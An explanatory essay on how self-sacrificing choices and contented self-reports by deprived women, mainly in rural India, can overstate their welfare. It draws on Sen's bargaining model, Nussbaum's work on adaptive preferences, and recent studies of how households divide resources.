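# Why self-sacrificing choices made under deprivation can mislead about welfare

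## What choices and self-reports are taken to show about welfare

Welfare, or well-being, here means how well a person's life goes for that person. Economists, governments and software designers often judge it from people's choices and from what people say about themselves. Both kinds of evidence become doubtful when people are very poor or hold a subordinate place in a family or caste, because deprivation and duty can lead them to give their own welfare little weight. An estimate of their welfare based on their choices may then be much too high, which matters to anyone who wants to help them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are the best-known writers on this problem.

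Take a woman in a poor farming household who cooks the evening meal. She serves her husband and his parents, then the children, and eats what remains in the pot, which on many evenings is not much. Nobody orders her to do this. When a visitor asks how she is, she says that she is well. The case is invented and kept simple on purpose. An observer who wanted to draw a conclusion about her welfare from the meal would have to reason roughly as follows:

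1. She ate what was left when she could have taken a full share.
2. So she prefers eating what is left to taking a full share.
3. So eating what is left is better for her.

Inferring welfare from choice works well enough for most purchases. Someone who picks tea over coffee at the same price probably likes tea more, and is probably a little better off with it. But the steps from choice to preference and from preference to welfare both rely on assumptions that can fail.

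To get from 1 to 2, the observer must assume that she knew her options and could take a full share without penalty. If it never occurred to her that a daughter-in-law could take a full share, she did not turn one down. If taking one would have brought a week of reproaches, her choice shows only that she preferred a small meal eaten in peace to a full share with reproaches. To get from 2 to 3, the observer must assume that she chose for her own benefit and knew enough about how the choice would affect her. She may have preferred the small meal because it helped her son, or she may never have connected her tiredness with months of small meals.

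Treating her answer to the visitor as evidence of her welfare also requires assuming that she takes the question to be about herself, judges by a standard that her circumstances have not already lowered, and feels free to answer truthfully. Even the first assumption is doubtful, because she may say "I am well" and mean that her children have eaten. Sen reported in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) that observers of rural India had often remarked that a typical village woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by saying how she thought her family was doing.

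### Revealed preference

Economists call a ranking inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference. Sen (1977) describes the procedure in *Rational Fools*, an essay on the picture of human beings in economic theory. When a person chooses x and rejects y, an observer declares that she has revealed a preference for x over y, gives x a higher number than y, and calls the numbers her utility. If the woman takes the small meal and leaves the full share, the small meal might get a 2 and the full share a 1. If she promptly did the opposite in the same circumstances, no single set of numbers would fit, and the observer would have to conclude that she was inconsistent or had changed her mind. In what Sen calls an "enchanted world of definitions", she will appear to maximise her own utility as long as she is consistent, whether she is a complete egoist, an altruist or a political militant.

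*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older models of utility start from a preference with some definite content, such as pleasure, and derive choice from it. Revealed preference theory starts from choice and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of it. Its utility numbers therefore contain no information about pleasure or health beyond what the choices already contained. If the woman chooses the small meal, her utility is higher with it by definition, but it doesn't follow that she is better off. Sen accepts defining "preferred" as either "chosen" or "better for the person". He objects to using both senses at once, because a claim that follows only from the two definitions then looks like a fact about the world.

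A passage of the same essay, reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), says that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his view of what ought to be done, and describe what he does. Sen remarks that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". They matter for the woman at the pot because what she does follows her idea of how a wife should behave and may still be bad for her health.

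The approach is motivated by the belief that the only way to find out what people really prefer is to watch what they do. Sen answers that this presumes too little, because there are other sources of information, such as asking the woman or weighing her. He says it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which her own welfare is only one. He grants that such compromises may seldom matter in the private purchase of most consumer goods. But sharing a pot of rice differs from buying tea, because every spoonful the woman takes leaves less for someone else at the table.

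A preference learner is a system that estimates what people want, or what benefits them, from their choices, ratings or statements. It commonly does this by finding the scores that best fit the observed behaviour. Designers who treat those scores as a measure of welfare repeat the step from 2 to 3, usually without having met the person concerned. A system used this way to learn from the woman's meals would count the small portion as good for her.

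### Sympathy and commitment

The assumption of a self-regarding motive combines several claims. Davis (2004), in *Identity and Commitment*, sets out three that Sen separated in later work. The first is that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and other features of her own life. The second is that her only goal is to maximise her welfare. The third is that she chooses entirely in pursuit of her own goals. Each can fail without the others. A mother who feels better when her son eats is a counterexample to the first, though her only goal may still be her own welfare. A mother who wants her son to finish school even if it leaves her worse off has a goal other than her own welfare. A woman who eats last because that is the rule for wives, though the rule serves no goal of hers, is not choosing in pursuit of her own goals.

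Sen made the main distinction, between sympathy and commitment, in 1977. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare, as when knowing about torture makes a person sick. A person shows commitment if the knowledge does not make him feel worse off, but he thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it. Defined more narrowly, commitment means choosing an act that one believes will bring less personal welfare than another available act.

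A story about two boys and two apples illustrates the contrast between sympathy and commitment. One boy lets the other choose first, and the other takes the larger apple. The first boy is annoyed, so the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the smaller one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he has. Sen points out that the first boy would have lost nothing if he had been ready to take the smaller apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure would have made up for it. His anger suggests that he was ready to take it out of commitment, even though it would leave him worse off.

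If the woman gives her son the larger portion out of sympathy, his meal does add to her welfare, so the inference from choice to welfare is partly right, though the gain may not make up for her hunger. If she does it out of duty, her choice doesn't show whether she gains. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, makes the strongest version of this point. Sen also has a wider definition of commitment, which covers an act that happens to be best for the person, provided she would have done it even if it were not. Peacock argues that, on this definition, a committed person may expect her act to raise her welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. Her reason for the act makes it committed, and an observer can't tell that reason from the meal alone.

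People who use "commitment" as a term of praise tend to overlook two features of the concept. First, the narrower definition requires a person to believe she is giving something up. Peacock notes that Sen uses the word "believes" to exclude people who simply fail to foresee what they will lose by an act. By the same reasoning, a woman who never thought a full share was open to her is not making a commitment in this sense. Second, Sen ties commitment to morals only in a very broad sense, which includes religious and political influences, and badly understood ideas along with well-argued ones. An act can therefore be a commitment even if the duty behind it is unfair. The wider definition is also hard to apply, because it depends on what a person would have done in other circumstances, and Sen admits that people are not always clear about this even in their own case.

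### Welfare and agency

Sen's Dewey Lectures of 1984, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treat well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Agency in this sense is the pursuit of whatever goals a person has, including goals other than her own welfare. Suppose the son finishes school, helped by the food his mother went without. She has succeeded as an agent, but her own life may have gone worse, with more illness and less strength. An observer who reads her choice as a sign of her welfare misses this loss. Looking only at her weight would also be incomplete, because it would leave out something she achieved and may be proud of.

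Sen uses functionings and capabilities to describe welfare without relying on choices or feelings. A functioning is something that a person does or is, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who fasts and someone who has no food may be equally undernourished, but only the one who fasts has the capability to be nourished. Whether the woman has this capability depends on what would happen if she filled her own plate first. Sen argues that undernourishment is bad for her whether or not she is inclined to answer questions about her welfare. He concedes that functionings are diverse and have no common unit, so a list of them does not add up to a score, and somebody still has to judge how much each is worth.

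Some scholars went further and concluded from the village woman's puzzlement that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in societies like hers. Sen replies that perceptions of individuality vary a good deal within such societies, and that politics or paid work outside the home can change them sharply. He adds that when a woman thinks only of her family's welfare, her attitude helps sustain an unequal division of food and medical care, so the absence of protest does not show the absence of inequality. This is convincing, but it leaves open whether any particular woman accepts her position or merely keeps quiet about it.

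Researchers can use mortality to check for deprivation without relying on anyone's perceptions. Sen gives 106 women per 100 men in Europe and North America in the 1980s and 97 in the less developed countries taken together, although women seem to have a biological advantage in survival when they receive similar food and care. Within India, the figure ranged from 87 or 88 in Haryana and Punjab to 103 in Kerala. If India had had the average African ratio, it would have had about 30 million more women. Sen calls the comparison extremely crude, and it cannot show who ate what in any household, but it points to deprivation on a scale that a survey of contentment could easily miss.

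### Three ways the inference fails

If the woman eats last for someone else's good, her choice is decent evidence about her goals but poor evidence about her welfare. Asking her may help, provided the question separates what she wants for her family from how she herself is doing.

Or she may have come to want less. According to Sen, this can happen when people are used to inequality, unaware that things could change, without hope of improvement, or willing to accept the established order as legitimate. Wanting only what seems feasible makes sense in such a position because it spares a person constant disappointment. But measures of happiness or satisfied desire will then show little of what she lacks. The four assumptions behind the argument about the meal do not fully cover this case. She might know that other women eat with their husbands, face no penalty, think only of herself and understand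 nutrition well, and still want no more than she gets because she gave up wanting more years ago. The observer must therefore also assume that her wants have not shrunk to fit her circumstances. Asking her does not help much, because the same resignation shapes her answer.

She may also have no acceptable alternative. If a full plate would bring a beating, the small meal probably is better for her than the full plate, and we can be right to infer that from her choice. But her choice doesn't show that the small meal is good for her, since all her options may be bad, or that she would choose it without the threat.

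All of this can be true of the same meal. She wants her son to have the egg, she has long since stopped thinking of a small dinner as a loss, and her mother-in-law would punish her for eating a large one. Each reason might be enough to produce the choice, so the causes are hard to separate by experiment. If the mother-in-law went away for a month and the woman still ate last, an observer might conclude that the threat had never mattered, even though it had been a sufficient reason alongside the others. The observer also couldn't tell whether she still ate last out of love for her son or from a habit of expecting little.

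## How family roles reduce the weight a woman gives her own welfare

A woman may eat last from love, habit and fear all at once. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen tried to explain how households arrive at such a division of food. He argued that it depends on how each person would manage if cooperation ended, what each takes to be his or her own interest, and who appears to provide the family's living. A wife or daughter-in-law is often at a disadvantage in all three respects, and she may still regard the result as the natural order.

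### Answering for the family

Das and Nicholas, whose 1981 work Sen cites, were among the scholars who doubted that personal welfare is a concept that applies to a village woman who, when asked about her own welfare, answers in terms of her family's. Sen disagrees for four reasons. People's sense of individuality varies and can change, and the woman's attitude helps to sustain inequality. Hunger and illness also harm her whatever she thinks. Finally, her sense of duty mostly influences her success as an agent, which is distinct from her well-being.

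A defender of Das and Nicholas could accept the first of these reasons and say that women acquire an idea of personal welfare only when their society changes. The third is harder to answer, because anaemia tires a woman whatever she thinks about herself.

Sen thinks a woman's view of herself is a poor guide to her welfare but can have a large effect on it, since a woman who never thinks of the extra food as hers is unlikely to press for it. The economist Bina Agarwal disputes how much such perceptions explain. *Self-sacrifice* (Erasmo, 2021) discusses a 1998 interview in which Sen returned to the subject. Anthropologists had asked rural Indian women whether they felt deprived, and the women had said no. Sen remarked that in this context "being more self-interested may do the world a lot more good", although he had criticized economists in *Rational Fools* for assuming that people act only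 from self-interest.

Erasmo takes the remark to show that Sen recognised self-sacrifice for the family as a motive distinct from self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A single remark is limited evidence for this, and Erasmo regrets that Sen never developed the idea. The word "self-sacrifice" may also not fit women who say that they are not deprived. On the definition that Erasmo quotes from the philosopher Mark Overvold, a person sacrifices herself only if she expects to lose by what she does, and these women may expect no loss.

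Social expectations may help explain why women, more than men, come to see the family's interest as their own. Badgett and Folbre (1999), in *Assigning care*, speak of "socially imposed altruism". People blame a mother who abandons her child more than a father who does the same, and they expect daughters to look after ageing parents. Experiments that Badgett and Folbre cite found no significant overall difference in altruism between men and women, but did find differences in how they expressed it. Men were more likely to help someone carry laundry, and women were more likely to help fold it.

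Such expectations can change. In American surveys from 1972 to 1982, 65 per cent of respondents agreed that everyone is much better off if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of home and family. By 1994 only 34 per cent agreed. Badgett and Folbre attribute the fall largely to women's entry into paid work, though the surveys measured what people approved of rather than how they lived. They also cite the political theorist Joan Tronto's suggestion that people with few chances to pursue their own interests may live through others. If so, some of a woman's devotion to her family is a result of deprivation, as low expectations can be.

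### Cooperation and conflict under one roof

Household members depend on each other to do most of their work. A man who ploughs all day relies on someone to cook, mind the children and carry food to the field. By combining these tasks, the family produces more than its members could separately. They must then divide the output, and a larger share for one leaves less for the others.

Sen calls the mixture of shared and conflicting interests within a family a cooperative conflict. Unlike a worker and an employer, a husband and wife usually live together and share each other's worries. They have to act as a team even when their interests clash, so a wife who openly presses for more can seem to be behaving badly.

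Some well-known economic models of the family leave out conflict between family members. In *A Treatise on the Family* (1981), Gary Becker proposed that family members voluntarily contribute and act in line with the goals of an altruistic head. The family then acts on a single "group preference function" identical to the head's own, even if he has no power to command the others. An economist can then treat the family as one person, so a wife's small share appears to be part of the best available outcome.

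That outcome is best by the head's preferences, however. A husband may care sincerely about his wife and still believe that women need little food, and then his altruism will not get her enough to eat. If one preference function governed the household, spending also shouldn't depend on which spouse earned the money. But Badgett and Folbre report that when women control income, more of it tends to go towards feeding children and keeping them healthy, and less towards alcohol. Jayachandran and Voena (2025), who review research on low- and middle-income countries in *Women's Power in the Household*, are more cautious. They find few studies with strong evidence that mothers invest more in children than fathers do, although the studies taken together point that way.

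Bargaining theory includes the conflict of interests within a family. In the two-person problem that the mathematician John Nash formulated in 1950, each person has clear interests, which a utility function represents exactly. If they fail to agree, each ends up at a breakdown position, which for a married couple is how each would fare if they stopped cooperating in the household. Many agreements would be better than breakdown for both. Among those where neither could do better without the other doing worse, the couple rank the agreements in exactly opposite orders. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their breakdown positions.

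Nash intended his bargaining solution as a reasonable settlement, but Sen finds it more plausible as a forecast. If a husband tells his wife that she must accept less because she would be even worse off alone than he had thought, he may well get his way, but that doesn't make the result just. Threats can weaken her position further. In a single round of bargaining, a threat to hurt her if the talks fail is not very credible, because he gains nothing by carrying it out. But spouses bargain for years, and he can carry out small threats along the way. Sen notes that wife-beating is common even in rich countries.

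His main objection is that Nash's solution uses too little information. It considers only the utility levels that the two people could reach together and those they would have if they failed to agree. It therefore assumes that people see their own interests accurately, but a woman's perceived interest, meaning what she takes to be in her interest, may leave out much of her welfare. It also ignores beliefs about who deserves what, which can make a very unequal division seem legitimate to everyone involved, including the person who gets least.

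### Sen's three responses

Sen doesn't put an exact formula in place of Nash's. He describes three ways in which the outcome should move, other things being equal:

1. **Breakdown well-being response.** If one person's well-being at the breakdown position were lower, the agreed outcome, if it changed, would be worse for that person's well-being.
2. **Perceived interest response.** If one person's idea of his or her self-interest gave less value to his or her own well-being, the agreed outcome, if it changed, would be worse for that person's well-being.
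3. **Perceived contribution response.** If one person appeared to contribute more to the group's overall prosperity, the agreed outcome, if it changed, would be more favourable to that person.

Each response only compares the same person in two situations, so to conclude that a wife gets less than her husband because her breakdown position is worse, Sen must also assume that the two would be treated alike in the same circumstances.

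Frequent pregnancy, the care of small children and illiteracy all worsen a woman's breakdown position by making it harder for her to live on her own. Badgett and Folbre add that years of housework and care build skills that are worth little outside that particular family. They also point out that people usually bargain by threatening to withhold something, but a mother can't tell her baby that she will stop loving it unless it stops crying.

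A family can badly misjudge who contributes most. Sen cites time-use studies in which women did a great deal of work, but the people around them saw their economic contribution as modest. People tend to notice who brings home money and overlook the hours of cooking and childcare that allow that person to earn it.

### Dividing ten units

Sen gives no exact solution, so these numbers are only an illustration. They use Nash's formula and treat units of consumption as units of welfare. A wife and husband together produce 10 units. If they stopped cooperating, she would have 1 and he would have 3. If her share is x, his is 10 − x, so her gain from cooperating is x − 1 and his is 7 − x. Nash's formula maximizes the product of these gains, (x − 1)(7 − x), which is largest when the gains are equal, at x = 4. She gets 4 units and he gets 6.

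Now suppose her brother, who would have taken her in, moves away, and her breakdown position falls to 0. The product becomes x(7 − x), and she gets 3.5. The household produces as much and she works as hard as before, but she gets half a unit less because she has nowhere to go.

Suppose the breakdown positions are again 1 and 3, but the woman perceives her interest as 0.8 times her share plus 0.2 times her husband's. She values an agreement that gives her x at 0.8x + 0.2(10 − x), or 0.6x + 2, and breakdown at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4. Her perceived gain from agreement is therefore 0.6x + 0.6. Multiplied by his gain of 7 − x, this gives 0.6(x + 1)(7 − x), which is largest at x = 3. She gets one unit less than if she considered only her own share, because she counts part of what her husband would lose in a breakdown as her own loss, which makes her more anxious to agree.

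The result depends on her giving weight to his share while he gives none to hers. If he also gave her share a weight of 0.2, the division would go back to 4 and 6. If she instead ignored his share and valued every unit of her own at half its worth, in breakdown as well as in agreement, Nash's formula would still give her 4, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number does not change the solution. Sen's qualification "if different" covers cases like this.

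To see the effect of perceived contribution, suppose that her view of her interests is undistorted but both of them think of him as the main provider. One way to represent this is to give her gain an exponent of 1/3 and his an exponent of 2/3. The couple then divide the surplus of 6 units in the ratio of one to two, so she gets 2 units on top of her breakdown position of 1, which again makes 3.

| Case | Expression to maximise | Her share | His share |
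|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown positions of 1 and 3 | (x − 1)(7 − x) | 4 | 6 |
| Her breakdown position falls to 0 | x(7 − x) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| She counts his share as part of her interest | 0.6(x + 1)(7 − x) | 3 | 7 |
| Her contribution seems smaller | (x − 1)^(1/3) × (7 − x)^(2/3) | 3 | 7 |
| His breakdown position rises to 5 | (x − 1)(5 − x) | 3 | 7 |

In the last case, the same division comes about for a different reason. The woman's circumstances and attitudes are as they were at the start, but the man could now manage well without her.

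An observer who sees her with 3 units can't tell which of these cases applies, and watching the household through good and bad harvests may not help. With the weights chosen here, the cases of perceived interest and perceived contribution both give her exactly one third of the surplus, whatever the breakdown positions are and however much the couple produce. The distinction matters because a women's group in which she talks about her own claims might help if she undervalues them, but it would do less if she knows her interests well and her family thinks that cooking isn't work.

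Her acceptance of 3 units also doesn't show that she prefers 3 to 4. Even when she counts his share as part of her interest, an extra unit for herself raises her perceived interest by 0.6, so she would take 4 if she could get it. She would prefer to give him units only if she weighted his share more heavily than her own.

### Earning outside the home

Sen looks for evidence of these responses mainly in women's paid work. Earnings can improve a woman's breakdown position, strengthen her sense that she has interests of her own, and make her contribution more visible. He quotes a 1980 study by Zarina Bhatty of women who made beedis, a kind of cheap cigarette, in the Indian city of Allahabad. Most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and most said their families treated them better because they brought in income.

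This is encouraging, but it rests partly on the women's own reports. Families that let women earn may also have treated them better to begin with.

Maria Mies described a contrasting case in 1982, the lace makers of Narsapur, also in India. Their lace sold on the world market, but traders recruited them as housewives who made it at home in their spare time. According to Mies, a lace maker came to regard her work as a supplement to her husband's and couldn't bargain for a fair wage. Sen infers that low pay reduced what her household could buy and that the low standing of her work reduced her share of it. The comparison with the beedi workers suggests that recognition matters as well as money, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, since badly paid women also have less to fall back on.

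Later research fits this picture fairly well. Jayachandran and Voena find that giving women more control over their earnings has clearer positive effects on their power than cash transfers aimed at women, which have mixed results. One possible explanation is that a transfer gives a woman money without changing her family's view of what she contributes.

Sen also compares large regions. In the table below, the activity-rate ratio is the proportion of women in officially recognised economic activity divided by the proportion of men. The life-expectancy ratio is women's life expectancy divided by men's. Both ratios are for 1980.

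| Region | Activity-rate ratio | Life-expectancy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Africa outside Northern Africa | 0.645 | 1.071 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, without China | 0.610 | 1.066 |
| Western Asia | 0.373 | 1.052 |
| Southern Asia | 0.336 | 0.989 |
| Northern Africa | 0.158 | 1.050 |

The two rankings agree except that Southern Asia and Northern Africa change places at the bottom. But there are only five regions, and they differ in many ways besides women's work. Northern Africa's activity ratio is less than half of Southern Asia's, but its life-expectancy ratio is considerably higher. China, which Sen left out, also fits the pattern poorly, because its activity ratio had risen sharply while its life-expectancy ratio, despite a substantial rise, still ranked rather low. The official category of economic activity also leaves out most of the unpaid work that Sen wants people to notice.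 Sen himself says the figures allow no definite conclusion, and they add little to the smaller studies.

### How one division shapes the next

A person who does well out of one arrangement usually enters the next with more bargaining power. A husband who goes out to work gains wages, experience and acquaintances who might help him if the marriage failed. His wife, who makes this possible by staying at home, gains none of these. Sen calls this process feedback transmission. Nobody has to plan it, because the more rewarding work also tends to strengthen a person's future position.

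The ten-unit household also illustrates this. Suppose the wife gives up her weaving so that her husband can take a job in town, and together they now produce 12 units. At first their breakdown positions are still 1 and 3, so Nash's formula gives her 5 and him 7, and both are better off than before. After some years she has lost her customers and he has learned a trade, so their breakdown positions are now 0 and 5, and the formula gives her 3.5 and him 8.5.

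The household is richer than when she wove, but she has less than the 4 units she had then. Her original decision may have been sensible given what she could see at the time. Sen cites the economist Robert Pollak's observation that deciding to work only at home also means deciding not to acquire skills in the labour market.

The process can continue from parents to children. Where women earn little, parents can expect less in return for raising a girl, and Sen thinks this may partly explain why families in northern India neglect daughters, especially second and later ones. A neglected daughter enters her own marriage with little schooling and poor health. Because the inequality can sustain itself once it exists, Sen considers it less important to know whether it began with the physical demands of pregnancy in hunting societies or, as Friedrich Engels argued, with private property. An automated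 system that allocated help according to past choices could reinforce the inequality.

### How households actually divide resources

When Sen wrote, he had to infer divisions within the household largely from illness, mortality and nutrition. Economists now estimate resource shares, the part of a household's total consumption that goes to each member. Most surveys record what a household buys but not who uses it, so researchers start with goods they can assign to someone, such as men's, women's and children's clothing. They then look at how spending on each kind changes as the household's total spending rises. In one simple version of the method, if spending on men's clothes rises faster than spending on women's, researchers infer that the men receive a larger share of all resources. This assumes that men's and women's demand for clothing responds in the same way to their own resources, which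 is questionable where custom teaches women to want less.

In *Sharing the Pie*, Brown, Calvi and Penglase (2021) applied a related method to food in Bangladesh. They estimated that in a reference household of one man, one woman, one boy and one girl, the man consumed 36 per cent of the budget, the woman 30 per cent and each child 17 per cent. When they counted poor people individually, the estimated rate of extreme poverty rose from 17 to 27 per cent, and a third of the poor lived in households that official measures class as non-poor. Less educated people and those with worse options outside the household were more likely to be in this group, as Sen's breakdown response would predict. The equal shares for boys and girls fit less well with his account of neglected daughters.

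A recent survey lets us compare such models with more direct measurement. In *Intrahousehold Allocation of Public and Private Goods and Poverty Measurement*, Palacios-Lopez, Gaddis and colleagues (2025) used data from about 1,000 Bangladeshi households, where interviewers had weighed food and asked who used which goods. On average, a man consumed 29 per cent of his household's resources, a woman 24 per cent and a child 19 per cent. The adults' shares are lower than in the reference household and the child's is slightly higher, but in both studies a woman receives about 83 per cent as much as a man.

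The models came close to the direct figures with ordinary clothing data, which gave 30 per cent for a man, 21 for a woman and 20 for a child. With other goods they could be far off. For a woman, health spending gave 16 per cent and personal care gave 30, with wide margins of error. The direct figures are also imperfect, because the person who cooked and served, usually the wife, reported what everyone had eaten the day before, and the researchers had to assume that some shared goods were divided evenly.

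Comparable estimates for many countries suggest the gap is widespread. Aminjonov, Bargain and Colacce (2025) find that women receive about a fifth less than men and have a poverty rate 60 per cent higher as a result. The imbalance is larger in poorer countries and, within countries, in poorer households. No single figure fits every household, and the World Bank notes that researchers have not agreed on sharing rules that apply worldwide.

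A woman's share can also change greatly over her life. Calvi (2016), in a draft of *Why Are Older Women Missing in India*, estimated that Indian women and men have roughly equal shares during women's main childbearing years, but that women's shares later fall to as little as 60 per cent of men's. At ages 45 to 79, poverty was on average 80 per cent more common among women than among men. The published article, Calvi (2020), reports that older women's poverty rates closely match their mortality rates by age.

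Calvi uses a woman's share as the measure of her bargaining power, but on Sen's account a woman with strong bargaining power may still take a small share if she sees her husband's gain as her own. A change in the law offers a better test. Between 1976 and 1994, five Indian states gave daughters the same inheritance rights as sons, but only if they were Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh or Jain and had not yet married. In the draft, Calvi used a survey of more than 80,000 married women to compare those covered by the reforms with those who were not, allowing for differences between states, religions and years of birth. The reforms lowered the probability of being underweight by about 4.5 percentage points, in a sample where 26 per cent were underweight, and also reduced anaemia.

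Calvi points out that the women's own health need not have improved, since women with more power might have passed the whole benefit on to their children. The reforms may have worked partly through better schooling or jobs, so the result doesn't isolate the breakdown position as the cause. But the improvement in the women's health is hard to explain if they had been going without only because they wanted others to have more.

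## How deprivation lowers what people want and report

Inheritance rights gave some Indian women more to fall back on, and their health improved. But a woman can gain such rights and still ask for no more than before, because she gave up wanting more long ago or never learned to want it. Sen calls this adjustment "cutting desires to shape" and mentions habit, hopelessness and acceptance of the established order among the reasons for it. A woman who has eaten small dinners since childhood has no full dinner to compare them with. If she remembers full dinners but sees no prospect of another, she may stop wishing for one because the wish only makes her unhappy. And if she believes that wives are entitled to less than husbands, she may blame her hunger on greed.

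An invented example shows how far this can distort a desire-based measure of welfare. Suppose a researcher measures welfare as the share of a person's wants that are satisfied. At twenty, a woman wants ten things, including enough food, some schooling and a say over money. She has three of them and scores 30 per cent. By forty she has the same three but has stopped wanting six of the others, so she scores three out of four, or 75 per cent. Her neighbour still wants all ten, has seven of them and scores 70 per cent. The researcher would conclude that the woman was doing better than her neighbour and much better than at twenty, although she has gained none of the things she lacked.

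One could reply that her life has improved in one way, because she is no longer unhappy about what she lacks. Sen can accept this, because he is willing to count the capability to be happy as one part of welfare. He objects only to using happiness to measure all the other parts.

### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster described a related process, which he named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Nussbaum discusses his account in detail in *Women and Human Development* (2000). For Elster, a preference is adaptive only if the person first wanted something, found it out of reach and then stopped wanting it, without controlling or noticing the process. This excludes people who change their minds by learning, deliberately train themselves to want less, or are manipulated by someone else. It also excludes wishful thinking, which changes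 how a person sees her situation rather than what she wants.

Elster suggests two ways to recognise an adaptive preference. First, it is likely to reverse when the options change, as with someone who prefers the city while living in the city and the country while living in the country. A preference that comes from experience usually lasts. Second, if someone wants to do a thing and is free to do it or not, Elster says, necessity can't have shaped the want. This second test seems too generous, because a daughter-in-law whose mother-in-law has died may be free to fill her plate and still want only a little, out of a habit she formed when she wasn't free.

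Nussbaum thinks Elster is too suspicious of people who adjust to reality. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea, and are probably better off. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks giving up such ambitions is often good. A short man who stops dreaming of professional basketball has done much as the fox did in the fable of the sour grapes, yet nobody would call him oppressed. Nussbaum argues that Elster needs an account of what people have a right to in order to distinguish this man from a serf who doesn't aspire to political equality, and that he doesn't supply one.

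Injustice also makes the woman's resignation to eating less different from the short man's resignation to his height. Nobody can make him taller, but her family could give her a full plate, and her resignation makes it easier for them to go on serving her less. Other people may profit from her low expectations and encourage them. Nussbaum quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one" and used education to bring women up to be submissive.

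The girls Mill describes don't fit the fable because, unlike the fox, they never wanted what they couldn't have. Nor do the women in Sen's examples who have gone without something all their lives. Sen's idea is broader than Elster's because it includes such cases. It is also narrower, because his examples all concern basic goods such as food and health, which excludes the basketball player. Writers still disagree about which of these features should define an adaptive preference.

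### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

Nussbaum's main examples are Indian women. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought that abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it because they depended on men and had left their own families to live with their husbands. She eventually left, and she now helps other battered women report their cases and presses the police to act. Her belief that the abuse was bad had not changed, but she had learned that her husband had violated her rights.

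Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and couldn't be promoted. She didn't protest. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children from her wages and did all the housework, and she saw nothing wrong in this either. But she strongly defended her bodily integrity, so her low expectations didn't extend to every part of her life. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma seemed to have no idea that she had rights and no sense that anyone was wronging her. Nussbaum counts her among the women who later came to value what they had undervalued, but focuses on her acquiescence.

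Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in the desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme set out to raise their awareness, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions. They didn't consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what the biggest change was, they answered, almost in chorus, that they were cleaner now.

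She thinks these women had to see that their situation was bad and then see themselves as citizens with a right to a better one, whereas Vasanti needed only the second step.

The programme also made the village women much more discontented. On the invented measure of satisfied wants, a woman who had three of the four things she wanted before the programme would score 75 per cent. If she then gained two more things but came to want ten in total, her score would fall to 50 per cent. An official who judged the programme by that score might close it, even though the women were happy with the improvements and, according to Nussbaum, wouldn't choose to go back.

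The cases are better evidence that people's views of themselves can change than of what these women believed before. Nussbaum met the village women after the programme, and people who have learned to see their past as deprivation may forget how much they minded it at the time. Jayamma's silence is also ambiguous. She knew that the kiln wouldn't change its wages, so she may have objected to them but seen no use in complaining.

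### Subjective welfarism and platonism

Critics ask what entitles an outsider to tell such women that they should want more, and some call the attempt brainwashing. Nussbaum answers by looking for a position between two extreme views about how a society should choose its basic political principles. Subjective welfarism holds that society should choose them by combining all existing preferences in some way, counting each equally. Platonism, as she uses the word, holds that what people want is irrelevant and that we need an independent argument to show that something is good.

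She respects the motives behind both views. Welfarists don't want to impose alien values on people or to treat one person's desires as worth less than another's. Platonists care about justice and know that desires can be an unreliable guide to it. But a welfarist would have to say that the kiln's wages should stay the same because Jayamma accepts them, and that the village women don't need clean water because they don't agitate for it. A platonist could argue for clean water without asking whether the women were pleased to have it, and would ignore what they had learned from living both with and without it.

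Nussbaum begins with a list of central capabilities, which she defends by independent argument, and gives people's informed desires a smaller, supporting role. The village women's unwillingness to go back is by itself only moderate support for the programme, since people can get used to clean water much as they got used to dirty water. The support would be stronger if the women still wanted clean water after the supply failed, because by Elster's first test their preference would then come from learning.

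The critics still have a point, because someone has to decide what goes on the list. Nussbaum replies in part that governments should secure people's opportunities for the things on the list and leave them free not to use those opportunities. She also argues that tradition and intimidation can shape even people's desire for basic liberties, so a government that never questions existing desires may serve democracy badly.

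We need surveys, rather than a few life stories, to establish how often deprived people underestimate their own deprivation. Most of the relevant surveys are about health.

### The widows of Singur

One of Sen's examples is a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine (Lal and Seal 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). According to Nussbaum, who takes the example from Sen, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective word. Since Indian widows tend to be badly off for food and health care, Sen concluded that quiet acceptance of deprivation had reduced the dissatisfaction they expressed.

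The contrast, though striking, is weak evidence. Sen's argument compares the widows' answers with what researchers know about Indian widows in general, not with medical examinations of the same women. Part of the gap may also come from the men. Nussbaum remarks that people used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented once their caretaker is gone. The widowers may also have been sicker. Jensen (2005), in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, notes that widowers remarry more often than widows. If the healthier men remarried, the remaining widowers would be an unhealthy group.

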